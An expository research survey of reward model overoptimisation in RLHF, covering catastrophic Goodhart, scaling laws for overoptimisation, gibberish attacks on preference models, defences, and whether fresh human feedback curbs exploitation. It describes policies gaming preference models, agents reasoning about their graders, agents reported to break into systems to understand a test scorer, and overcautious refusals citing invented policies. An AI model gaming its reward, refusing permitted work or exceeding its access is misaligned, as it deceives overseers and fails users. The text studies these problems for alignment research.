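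They write the score as a sum, $U = V + X$, in which $V$ is the answer's true quality and $X$ is the preference model's error. The result depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very high values become rare among the starting model's answers. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

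Power laws such as $P(X > x) = x^{-3}$ have heavy tails. Normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

Their first theorem says that if a distribution of scores has a heavy tail, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$ there is another distribution with an average above $M$ and a KL divergence from the original below $\epsilon$. The proof constructs one. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$, for some fixed number $c$. Each of these scores exceeds $t$, so the average goes up by roughly $c$ or more. The KL cost is approximately

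$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{c/t}{P(X > t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the penalty tends to zero as the threshold rises, which doesn't happen with a light tail. The figures below use $c = 10$, and the average score rises by at least about 10 points in every case.

| Threshold | New probability above it | KL cost, tail $x^{-3}$ | KL cost, tail $e^{-x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
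| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the exponential tail, a different method would need slightly fewer nats, but no method can achieve a 10-point gain with fewer than 7.6. With the power law, the number of nats needed for that gain can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The result also applies to language models because a policy generates its answer one token at a time, and the score depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of whole answers therefore corresponds to some set of next-token probabilities.

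In the second row, the policy answers exactly as before 99.999% of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality has a light tail, average quality cannot move far from the starting model's when the KL divergence is close to zero. The average score can therefore grow without limit while quality barely changes, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for the best policy also fails in this case. A heavy-tailed score makes $Z$ infinite for every $\beta$, so no penalty of this form can bound the objective.

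The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow, in which case quality might improve too. But they do not expect a fixed limit on the divergence, like the target that Ziegler and colleagues used, to solve the problem. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploits are. Once exploits account for most of the score, the policy can sometimes score higher within the limit by giving up quality for more extreme exploits.

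A more encouraging theorem applies when error and quality are independent and both have light tails. If quality also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. In their counterexample, errors average zero at every level of quality, but only answers of middling quality have any error. Selecting for very high scores then picks out middling answers with large errors.

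### Measuring the tails of real preference models

Strictly speaking, no real preference model has a heavy tail, because a model with a limited context can read only finitely many strings, and one of them must have the highest score. Kwa and colleagues count a tail as heavy if it looks heavy over the range that matters and reaches large enough values. They examined two open preference models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha.

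Both models first scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. The smaller model's scores were close to a normal distribution. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Starling then scored 16,000 shorter texts by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic starting model, and these scores looked roughly normal.

Sampling reveals little about strings rarer than about one in 16,000, so they also searched for high-scoring strings directly. After 1,000 rounds of gradient-guided token swaps on strings of 133 tokens, the best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts. Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340, or roughly 1 in 24,000 per token, making it even less likely than the invented string above. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would incur a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.019 points on average. (The paper prints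 a gain of 0.026, but its own figures give 0.019.) The gain would exceed the KL penalty only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0014.

These measurements suggest that the KL penalty did hold back nonsense of this kind, at least for two preference models from 2023 and a modest search. Zhang and colleagues later found far larger leads with a different model and a much longer search. Kwa and colleagues themselves said that stronger optimisation might turn up heavier tails. They also noted that light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls, yet other researchers had observed it. They suggest that error and quality are not independent, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of RLHF.

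Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question in two experiments in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They agree that common open preference models appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so in the first experiment they created a heavy tail artificially by raising the absolute value of a small preference model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the sign. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but makes high scores far more extreme. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these scores and used a larger preference model, which was not used in training, as the gold model. Under a KL penalty, the gold score first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the starting model.

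They then replaced the KL divergence with a relative called the Rényi divergence. For an order $\alpha$ above 1, it is

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_y \pi(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. This formula averages a power of the ratio before taking the logarithm, so a few answers that have become vastly more probable can dominate the result. In the power-law example, the two changes with KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 nats have values of about 11.5 and 18.4 nats under this formula at $\alpha = 2$, so the more extreme exploit now has the larger value. With orders from 2 to 10, the gold score in the experiment rose and then mostly levelled off.

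The second experiment used a version of the gibberish attack with a smaller attacker, answers of at most 512 tokens and a penalty with $\beta = 1$. With the KL penalty, the upper tail of the score distribution grew heavier. The target's score kept rising, while the score from an outside preference model rose and later fell. With the Rényi penalty, the two scores rose together and levelled off.

This is weaker evidence about ordinary policies than it may seem. Catastrophic Goodhart depends on the tail of the starting model's scores, but Zhang, Li and colleagues measured the scores of an attacker in training. Because of the mapping, the penalty also did not apply to the scrambled text that the target scored. The outside model scored that text without the prompt, so its score is a doubtful measure of quality.

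### Policies shaped by scores and agents that seek them

The only search for high scores discussed so far is the one the training algorithm carries out. A trained policy might also search for high-scoring text itself whenever it answers. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that training with scores need not produce such a policy. In policy-gradient training, scores change the network's weights and so shape how it writes. A policy that has become polite in this way can write politely without representing the preference model or aiming for a high score.

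Turner contrasts this with an agent whose main or only aim is a high rating from a grader. In his example, one child wants to work hard at school, and another wants only to act in ways that his mother would rate as hard work. At first they behave alike. As the second child comes to understand his mother's judgment better, he finds more of its mistakes, and he might eventually discover that a meaningless scribble on a blackboard, the counterpart of a gibberish input, would get an absurdly high rating. The first child might never think of the scribble, and even if he did, he would have no reason to draw it because he wants to work hard.

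An agent of the second kind also faces a statistical problem known as the optimiser's curse. When it rates many plans and picks the one with the highest rating, it tends to pick one it has overrated. If all the plans are equally good and the errors in their ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-rated of three plans is overrated by 0.85 on average, and the highest-rated of a thousand by 3.2. Turner notes that he seldom compares more than about three plans and spends most of his effort coming up with sensible ones.

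Readers objected on several grounds. One argued that planning may be essential to capable systems. In that case, the reader said, developers will have to make planning safe, and advising them not to build systems that look for high-scoring plans wouldn't help them do that. Turner answered that he objected only to making the evaluation itself the goal, not to planning in general.

Another reader pointed out that people often fall for harmful ideologies that they or others arrived at sincerely. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across such ideas just as often, even if it never tried to fool its own judgment. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed. He still expected an agent that reflects on its own reasoning to avoid them where it could, whereas an agent pursuing ratings would seek them out.

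Another objection applies more directly to preference models. Developers who want a system that values diamonds will get one that values diamonds as it understands them, and its understanding may differ from theirs. To the developers, the result could look just like the exploitation of a grader, although the system was never interested in ratings. Similarly, a chat policy with a habit of flattery isn't seeking a high score when it flatters, but it may have the habit only because the preference model overrated flattering answers. Turner's distinction therefore gives a reason to expect that a trained policy won't search for gibberish, but much less reason to expect that its habits match the intended goal.

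### Models that reason about their graders

The distinction is harder to apply to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model could reason about what a grader is likely to reward, draft several versions and choose the one it predicts will score best. If this raised scores, training would reinforce it, and the policy would gradually come to seek high scores rather than merely be shaped by them. Agents do sometimes try to learn how they are scored. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand the test's scorer, though that scorer was not a preference model.

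Reasoning also weakens the sampling argument. The figure of $10^{-200}$ assumed that each token was unlikely even given everything before it. But once a policy has settled on a string, it can easily copy it out, and 50 tokens at 99% each have a joint probability of about 60%. The hard part is finding the string. A policy may be able to find a readable exploit just by guessing well what graders like. A gibberish string depends on quirks in one network's weights, and it is hard to see how a model could work those out in words without scoring very many attempts. Reasoning therefore seems more likely to produce better readable exploits than gibberish.

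A KL penalty that covers the reasoning as well as the answer still counts against the policy when it first writes an improbable string in its reasoning. But training for reasoning often omits the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for such training, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. This carries little risk in *DAPO*, because a fixed rule compares the final answer with the correct one and there is no preference model to fool. Developers who used the same recipe with a preference model would be relying on sampling alone to keep the policy away from high-scoring nonsense.

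## What policies exploit when the preference model is never updated

The exploits that ordinary training can find are easiest to study when developers never update the preference model after fitting it. Researchers first did this with Atari games, whose built-in scores measure how well a policy actually plays.

### Atari agents trained on old comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tried a version of their method that collected every comparison at the start of training. They ran each game three times with 5,500 comparisons. A program replaced the human raters and preferred whichever clip earned more points, so rater mistakes can't explain what went wrong.

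The agents did poorly. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because the early clips showed an untrained player, who misses often and hardly ever scores, so the preference model could learn that missing is bad but had few examples of scoring to learn from. More generally, Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent meets different situations as it learns, so a model fitted to the early ones captures only part of the true goal.

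In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze preference models that had much better data. They first trained agents on nine games for 50 million steps each, with 500 comparisons at the start and another 6,300 spread over the run. They then froze the preference model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

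New agents trained with a finished, frozen preference model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback, though a finished model might be expected to make learning easier. In three games they did much worse. With continuing feedback, agents averaged about 35,000 points in Hero, 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. With the frozen model, game scores in these three collapsed while the scores from the preference model kept rising.

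The labels for these preference models came from one agent's whole training, including the late stages. But the new agent behaved differently and reached situations that the labels did not cover. Ibarz and colleagues also point to timing. The preference model learns from clips of 25 steps, so it may detect something good in a clip without identifying which step earned the points. An agent might then repeat the moments around a scoring event without completing it. With continuing feedback, performance sometimes dropped in the same way, but only temporarily, and they found lasting exploitation only with frozen models.

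### A larger model in place of raters

Written answers have no game score to check against, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference model as a gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. They then fitted smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure quality along the way.

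They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which changes no weights: the starting model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the preference model picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence from the starting model then depends only on $n$:

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues write $d$ for the square root of the divergence. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting model averages zero, and scaled them to a standard deviation of 1. Two formulas fitted the results:

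$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ by method and preference model. The paper calls them α and β, but we use different letters because β is also the usual symbol for the weight of the KL penalty. A larger $a$ makes the initial gain faster, and a larger $b$ makes the gain end sooner. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the smaller preference model's score continues to rise. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't hold for very small distances.

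Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

### Where quality peaks

The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n sampling, this happens at $d = a/2b$, where the gold score is $a^2/4b$. (One caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance of the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where the gold score is $b\,e^{a/b-1}$.

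Take $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$ as round numbers, chosen for illustration and not measured. Best-of-n sampling then gives these results:

| Answers sampled per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

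Ten samples are enough to get most of the gain, and the gain doesn't disappear completely until $n$, the number of samples, reaches 24 million, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

Reinforcement learning can pass its peak much more easily. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 0.90 after 20 nats and is back to zero at 148 nats. For any values of $a$ and $b$, the whole gain is gone when $d$ reaches $e$, or about 2.7, times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If both patterns hold that far, the gold score returns to its starting value in a run about 2.7 times as long as the one that ends at the peak.

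Divergence in nats is not directly comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the smaller model's score instead of against divergence, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

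In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that under best-of-n sampling and similar methods, true quality either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once as optimization increases, however quality relates to the score.

That is too general. Suppose the only good answers are those that score between the 20th and 30th percentiles of the starting model's answers, or between the 90th and 95th. The chance of picking a good one is 15% with one sample, 14.25% with two, about 26% with 13 and under 1% with 100, so the curve falls, rises and then falls again. Under best-of-n sampling, the curve can have only one peak if quality rises with the score up to some point and then falls. This is plausible for a trait like length, since extra length may help at first and then become padding.

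Khalaf and colleagues also propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the peak and stops there. It leaves the preference model unchanged, but it needs true quality scores for a set of answers.

### What moves the peak

Larger preference models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ hardly depended on the preference model's size, while $b$ fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect on the peak. In the example with $a = 0.5$, lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55.

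More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, preference models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not raise the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two preference models with equal error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that error through size or data.

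In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger policy did not appear to find exploits faster. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its preference model score and its gold score was almost the same. They compared only these two sizes, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems capable enough to manipulate the preference model deliberately, which they did not think GPT-3 policies could do.

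At any given divergence, a policy trained with the KL penalty got a higher score from the smaller preference model than one trained without it, but its gold score was no better. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. That can still help when training would otherwise continue far past the peak gold score, which may be why other experiments have found a benefit. Gao and colleagues add that the result could be sensitive to their training settings.

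### Why noise alone does not lower quality

Suppose the score is the sum of true quality $Q$ and an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$E[Q \mid Q + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the errors have a quarter of the variance of quality, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of quality on average. Optimisation then raises quality by less than it raises the score, but it never makes answers worse.

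The measured gold scores did fall, so the errors must have had another form, as Kwa and colleagues later suggested. Gao and colleagues mostly blame answers unlike those in the preference model's training data. For example, a model that has learned to reward length may keep doing so after length stops helping. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, policies produced very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

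### What overoptimised policies write

Gao and colleagues used a preference model with only 12 million parameters to choose among the 1.2-billion-parameter policy's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples it chose "A sponge", which is correct. From 100 it chose a description of a tornado, and from 30,000 a sentence describing potholes as structural weaknesses that let water in.

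| Answer | Smaller model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Sponge (best of 10) | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Tornado (best of 100) | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| Pothole (best of 30,000) | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado and pothole answers are fluent but wrong, and anyone who knows the riddle could mark them down, so they are readable exploits. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, so this wrong answer counts as an improvement in the experiment.

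Best-of-$n$ sampling could hardly have produced gibberish, because it makes any kind of answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. If the starting model writes gibberish once in ten million answers, best-of-60,000 sampling will produce it at most 0.6% of the time. Quality can evidently fall a long way among answers that the starting model already writes, so overoptimisation does not require strange text.

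Reinforcement learning has no such limit, but it usually still produces readable text. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained policies from four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 check the answers against a list of common exploits compiled from earlier work: excessive caution, answers that miss the question, and verbose or repetitive text. Such answers were more common on prompts that test for harmful responses than on ordinary requests for help. This is consistent with the refusals that cited invented usage policies in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues. Because GPT-4 worked from a fixed list, the method was not designed to find new kinds of exploit.

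The flaws a policy develops depend on what its preference model overrates. A policy trained with the open models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested would be more likely to start writing vague or jargon-filled answers than flattering ones.

So far, true gibberish has appeared mainly in purpose-built attacks, such as those by Zhang and colleagues and by Bukharin and colleagues.

### Ensembles and filtered preference models

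Developers who can't collect new comparisons can still try to limit the damage from a preference model's errors. One method is to train an ensemble of preference models on the same data and use their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This helps against errors that arise by chance in one model, but not against errors that all the models share.

Miao and colleagues change how the preference model learns. Their InfoRM first compresses each answer into a short, noisy code and then computes the score from that code alone. With $X$ for the text, $S$ for the code and $Y$ for the rater's choice, training maximises

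$$I(S;Y) - \lambda\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much information two quantities share and $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term favours codes that predict the choice. The second discourages codes that carry other details of the text, such as its length when length doesn't help the prediction.

When a policy exploited the score, its answers usually had codes far from those of the starting model's answers. Miao and colleagues therefore added a penalty on this distance, which they use in place of the KL penalty. They had GPT-4 compare the resulting policy with others. For Llama-3-8B, the percentages of wins, ties and losses were:

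| Compared with a policy trained on | Requests for help | Prompts testing for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference model | 41.7 / 38.5 / 19.8 | 72.9 / 21.5 / 5.6 |
| Standard model plus KL penalty | 71.2 / 21.9 / 6.9 | 42.1 / 39.1 / 18.8 |
| Ensemble, average score | 38.1 / 41.1 / 20.8 | 56.3 / 34.4 / 9.3 |

The new method won every comparison, but its margin varied greatly with the opponent. On the prompts testing for harm, where exploitation was common, an ordinary KL penalty removed much of that margin. On requests for help, the policy with the KL penalty was the weakest opponent, so the penalty seems to have limited real improvement. Miao and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues for the claim that the KL penalty harms performance, but Gao and colleagues found only that the penalty did not improve the trade-off.

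Standard accuracy tests would barely have shown the difference between the preference models. For Llama-2-7B, InfoRM predicted 73.7% of held-out choices from the dataset of helpful answers, and the standard model predicted 73.6%. On RewardBench, which contains other kinds of comparison, InfoRM scored 68.7% and the standard model 64.9%.

### Discounting doubtful updates

A defence can also leave the preference model as it is and change only how training uses its scores. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the sign of the advantage, which in GRPO is positive for answers that score above their group's average. An error in the score does the most harm when it lifts a bad answer above that average.

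Their method estimates how easily this could happen. Because the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features $\phi_j$, the advantage $A_j$ equals the weights times the difference between $\phi_j$ and the group's average features $\bar\phi$. The smallest change to the weights that would flip the sign has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert \phi_j - \bar{\phi} \rVert}$$

Training then multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is a threshold set for each batch. Suppose an answer has an advantage of 0.5 and its features lie at a distance of 2 from the average. Then $\Delta_j$ is 0.5/2 = 0.25, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the factor is 0.6, so the advantage shrinks to 0.3. If the distance were 10, $\Delta_j$ would be 0.5/10 = 0.05 and the factor would be −1, so training would make the answer less likely even though its score is above average.

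Ono and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on general instructions, with gold models as judges. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won against human-written reference answers. Plain training used a variant of GRPO, and the ensemble consisted of three smaller preference models.

| Policy and task | Starting model | Plain training | Ensemble | Sign method |
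|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

On general instructions, plain training left both policies worse than the models they started from. The sign method avoided this, but its advantage on summaries ranged from 39 points for the smallest policy to zero for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The ensemble did worse than plain training on all four summary tasks. For Pythia 1B, using larger ensemble members did not help.

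These gains may be hard to reproduce in practice. For every method, Ono and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the best win rate according to the gold model. Developers who have only a fixed preference model can't measure that win rate, and they could lose much of the benefit by choosing poor settings.

In the experiments with Pythia 1B, the preference model's accuracy on pairs of the policy's own answers fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing, as plain training moved the policy away from the starting model. With the sign method, accuracy stayed around 60%. Stopping plain training at its best point, a divergence of about 100 nats, would still have given a lower gold score than the sign method reached at the end.

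However, the sign method still needed the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without the method.

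## The argument that fresh human feedback limits exploitation

In the experiments that went furthest wrong, nobody corrected the preference model once training had begun. If raters keep comparing the policy's latest answers, they will read its exploits too, and developers can refit the preference model to their verdicts. The case for relying on this has five premises:

1. An exploit can raise the policy's average score by much only if it is common among the policy's answers.
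2. Raters who compare samples from the current policy will then come across it.
3. They mark it down.
4. Refitting lowers the preference model's score for the exploit and for similar answers.
5. All this happens before the policy has gone far in the wrong direction.

If the premises hold, the preference model only has to be accurate, on average, about what the current policy writes, not about every possible input. It could keep giving high scores to the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found indefinitely without doing harm, because an ordinary policy never produces that gibberish.

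The first premise follows mostly from arithmetic, because an exploit raises the average score by its share of the answers multiplied by its lead in score. The premise can fail when scores are heavy-tailed, as in the power-law example, where exploits in 0.001% of answers raised the average by about 10 points. But researchers have measured much smaller leads. If an exploit had the gibberish attack's 26.3-point lead and appeared in one of every 10,000 answers, it would raise the average by only 0.0026 points.

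### One round of correction

Suppose the preference model scores an answer that keeps repeating a phrase 2 points above a good answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters should then choose the repetitive answer with odds of $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1, which is 88% of the time. Suppose raters instead choose the good answer 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. To match those odds, the model would have to score the good answer ln 19, or about 2.94 points, above the repetitive one. With enough such comparisons, refitting the model moves the gap by about 4.94 points.

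The effect on the policy can be large. Suppose the starting model repeats itself like this in 1% of its answers, all its other answers are equally good, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Under the formula for the best policy, a lead of 2 multiplies the odds of a repetitive answer by $e^{2/0.5}$, or about 55, which raises the share of repetitive answers to 36%. After the refit, the same formula divides the original odds by $19^2 = 361$, so the best policy repeats itself in about 0.003% of answers, far below the starting model's 1%.

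The correction also spreads to answers that no rater has seen. If the preference model's score is a weighted sum of features, one small fitting step on this pair changes the weights, on average, by

$$\Delta\eta = \alpha\,(0.95 - 0.12)\,\left(\phi_{\text{good}} - \phi_{\text{repetitive}}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, 0.95 is how often raters chose the good answer, and 0.12 is how often the model expected them to. The score of any other answer $y$ then changes by $\Delta\eta^{\top}\phi(y)$. An answer whose features resemble those of the repetitive one loses points, and an answer that shares nothing with either one keeps its score. The first factor shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches the raters' actual choices, so confident mistakes get the largest corrections.

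How well fresh feedback limits exploitation depends on how the preference model represents text. If the model uses similar features for padding and for the chorus of a song, learning to penalize padding will also lower its scores for songs until raters have compared some songs. If it represents repeated words and repeated sentences quite differently, learning to penalize one will do little to lower its scores for the other, and the policy can switch to the exploit that still scores well.

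### What raters can see in a sample

The table shows how likely raters are to see an exploit with a 2-point lead if they read 2,000 randomly chosen answers from the current policy.

| Share of answers with the exploit | Gain in average score | Expected appearances in 2,000 answers | Chance of at least one | Answers needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 20 | nearly 100% | 300 |
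| 0.1% | 0.002 | 2 | 86% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 18% | 30,000 |

If the exploit appears in twenty comparisons, that is enough to show which way the preference model should be corrected. If each rater has a 5% chance of choosing the exploit, the probability that at least 10 of 20 raters choose it is about one in 90 million. A single appearance is much weaker evidence, because one comparison among thousands has little influence on the model's fit.

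An exploit can also be too common for comparisons to correct. A rater's choice between two answers gives information about the exploit only if exactly one of them contains it. If a share $p$ of answers contains the exploit, $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs meet this condition, which is half of them at 50%, about 2% at 99%, and none at 100%. When every answer contains the exploit, the comparisons can't determine how the preference model should score it.

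Ziegler and colleagues had some protection against this. To measure progress, they regularly asked raters to choose among four answers, two from the starting model and two from the current policy, and they added these comparisons to the preference model's training data. Even if all of the policy's answers had come to share a habit, raters would still have seen them next to answers without it.

Averages over all prompts can also hide an exploit. A policy might use one in every answer to a certain type of question, but if only one prompt in 10,000 asks that type of question, the exploit appears in just 0.01% of all answers. Training still rewards it whenever such a prompt comes up. Miao and colleagues found that exploits were more common on prompts that test for harmful responses, so a random sample of everyday requests could miss much of the problem.

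Developers can make raters more likely to see an exploit by choosing which answers they read. An adversarial input has a high score by definition, so developers could sample 200,000 answers and send raters the 2,000 with the highest scores. An exploit that appears in 0.01% of answers would occur about 20 times, and most or all of those answers would reach the raters if they scored far enough above the rest. If they scored only slightly higher, they would be hard to separate from good answers that also scored well.

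Even so, the loop mainly protects average behaviour. Suppose a policy gives dangerously wrong medical advice in 0.01% of its answers and pads 1% of them, and each dangerous answer does 10,000 times as much damage as a padded one. The bad advice then does 100 times as much total damage as the padding, but raters are far more likely to notice the padding. The score doesn't measure damage either. If 95% of raters reject an answer, the fitted gap is 2.94 whether the answer is padded or dangerous.

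The distinction also applies in reverse, since many exploits do little harm. FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, gives a toy example in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). A self-driving car gets 1 point for reaching its destination, loses 10 for crashing, and because of an error gets 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs. Circling wastes the passenger's time, but the car still has a strong incentive not to crash.

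### How quickly raters have to respond

Raters also have to catch an exploit before it spreads. FAR AI's essay says that feedback on the current policy helps, but that there is a significant risk the policy will exploit the preference model faster than people can correct it.

A simple model illustrates how fresh feedback can limit an exploit. Suppose an exploit starts in 0.01% of answers and each update multiplies its odds by 1.05. Both numbers are invented, and in real training the factor would vary. If raters judge 2,000 answers every 50 updates, the exploit's share is 0.11% at the next collection, and they can expect to see it about twice. By the collection after that, its share is 1.3%, and they can expect to see it about 26 times. Refitting the preference model at that point stops the exploit while nearly 99% of answers are still free of it.

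If raters judge answers only every 250 updates, the share of answers that use the exploit goes from 0.01% to 95% between two collections. The raters will certainly notice the exploit, but the policy has spent most of that time learning to use it, and only about one pair in ten now contains one answer with the exploit and one without.

For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation runs had about 3,900 batches of 512 answers and 19 refits, or roughly one refit per 200 batches. They did not space the refits evenly. Their schedule for collecting labels was

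$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - (1 - n/T)^2\right)$$

where $l(n)$ is the number of labels they wanted before the policy wrote its $n$th answer, $N_0$ is the number at the start, $N$ is the final total and $T$ is the 2 million answers in the run. Three quarters of the labels collected during training were therefore due by the halfway point, and only 1% fell in the last tenth. Because they refitted after equal numbers of new labels, about half of the refits came in the first 30% of the run. An exploit that emerged late would have met much slower correction than one that emerged early.

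### The dispute over the cost in labels

A reader of FAR AI's essay objected that ordinary RLHF doesn't need a preference model that withstands attack if people keep giving feedback. It does need raters whom the policy can't fool, but the reader considered that a separate problem. The reader argued that a fragile preference model only makes training less efficient, because people have to supply more labels to correct the latest exploits.

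Adam Gleave of FAR AI restated the argument as a cycle of exploitation and correction that, after enough rounds, produces a robust preference model. The reader disagreed that the model would become robust, arguing that a strong enough search could always fool it. But the model only had to reflect people's preferences among the answers the policy was currently giving, and each batch of labels would then make a little more optimisation safe.

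Gleave accepted much of this argument. Developers deploy the policy, not the preference model, so errors left in the preference model don't matter if the final policy is good. He later added that, for ordinary RLHF, the worst outcome would be a policy that keeps moving from one exploit to another, which he thought would be useless but probably not very dangerous.

Their main disagreement was about how many labels the process would take. Gleave argued that the number might grow exponentially if people had to correct most exploits one by one, but only linearly if the preference model generalised well from each correction. For example, exploits might be built from 20 stylistic tricks, each either present or absent. If marking down a trick once lowers its score everywhere, 20 corrections are enough, which at 20 comparisons each takes 400 labels. If every combination needs its own correction,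 there are $2^{20}$ corrections, or about a million, which takes about 21 million labels. Gleave said that if the number did grow exponentially, developers might as well drop the preference model and have people score the policy's answers directly.

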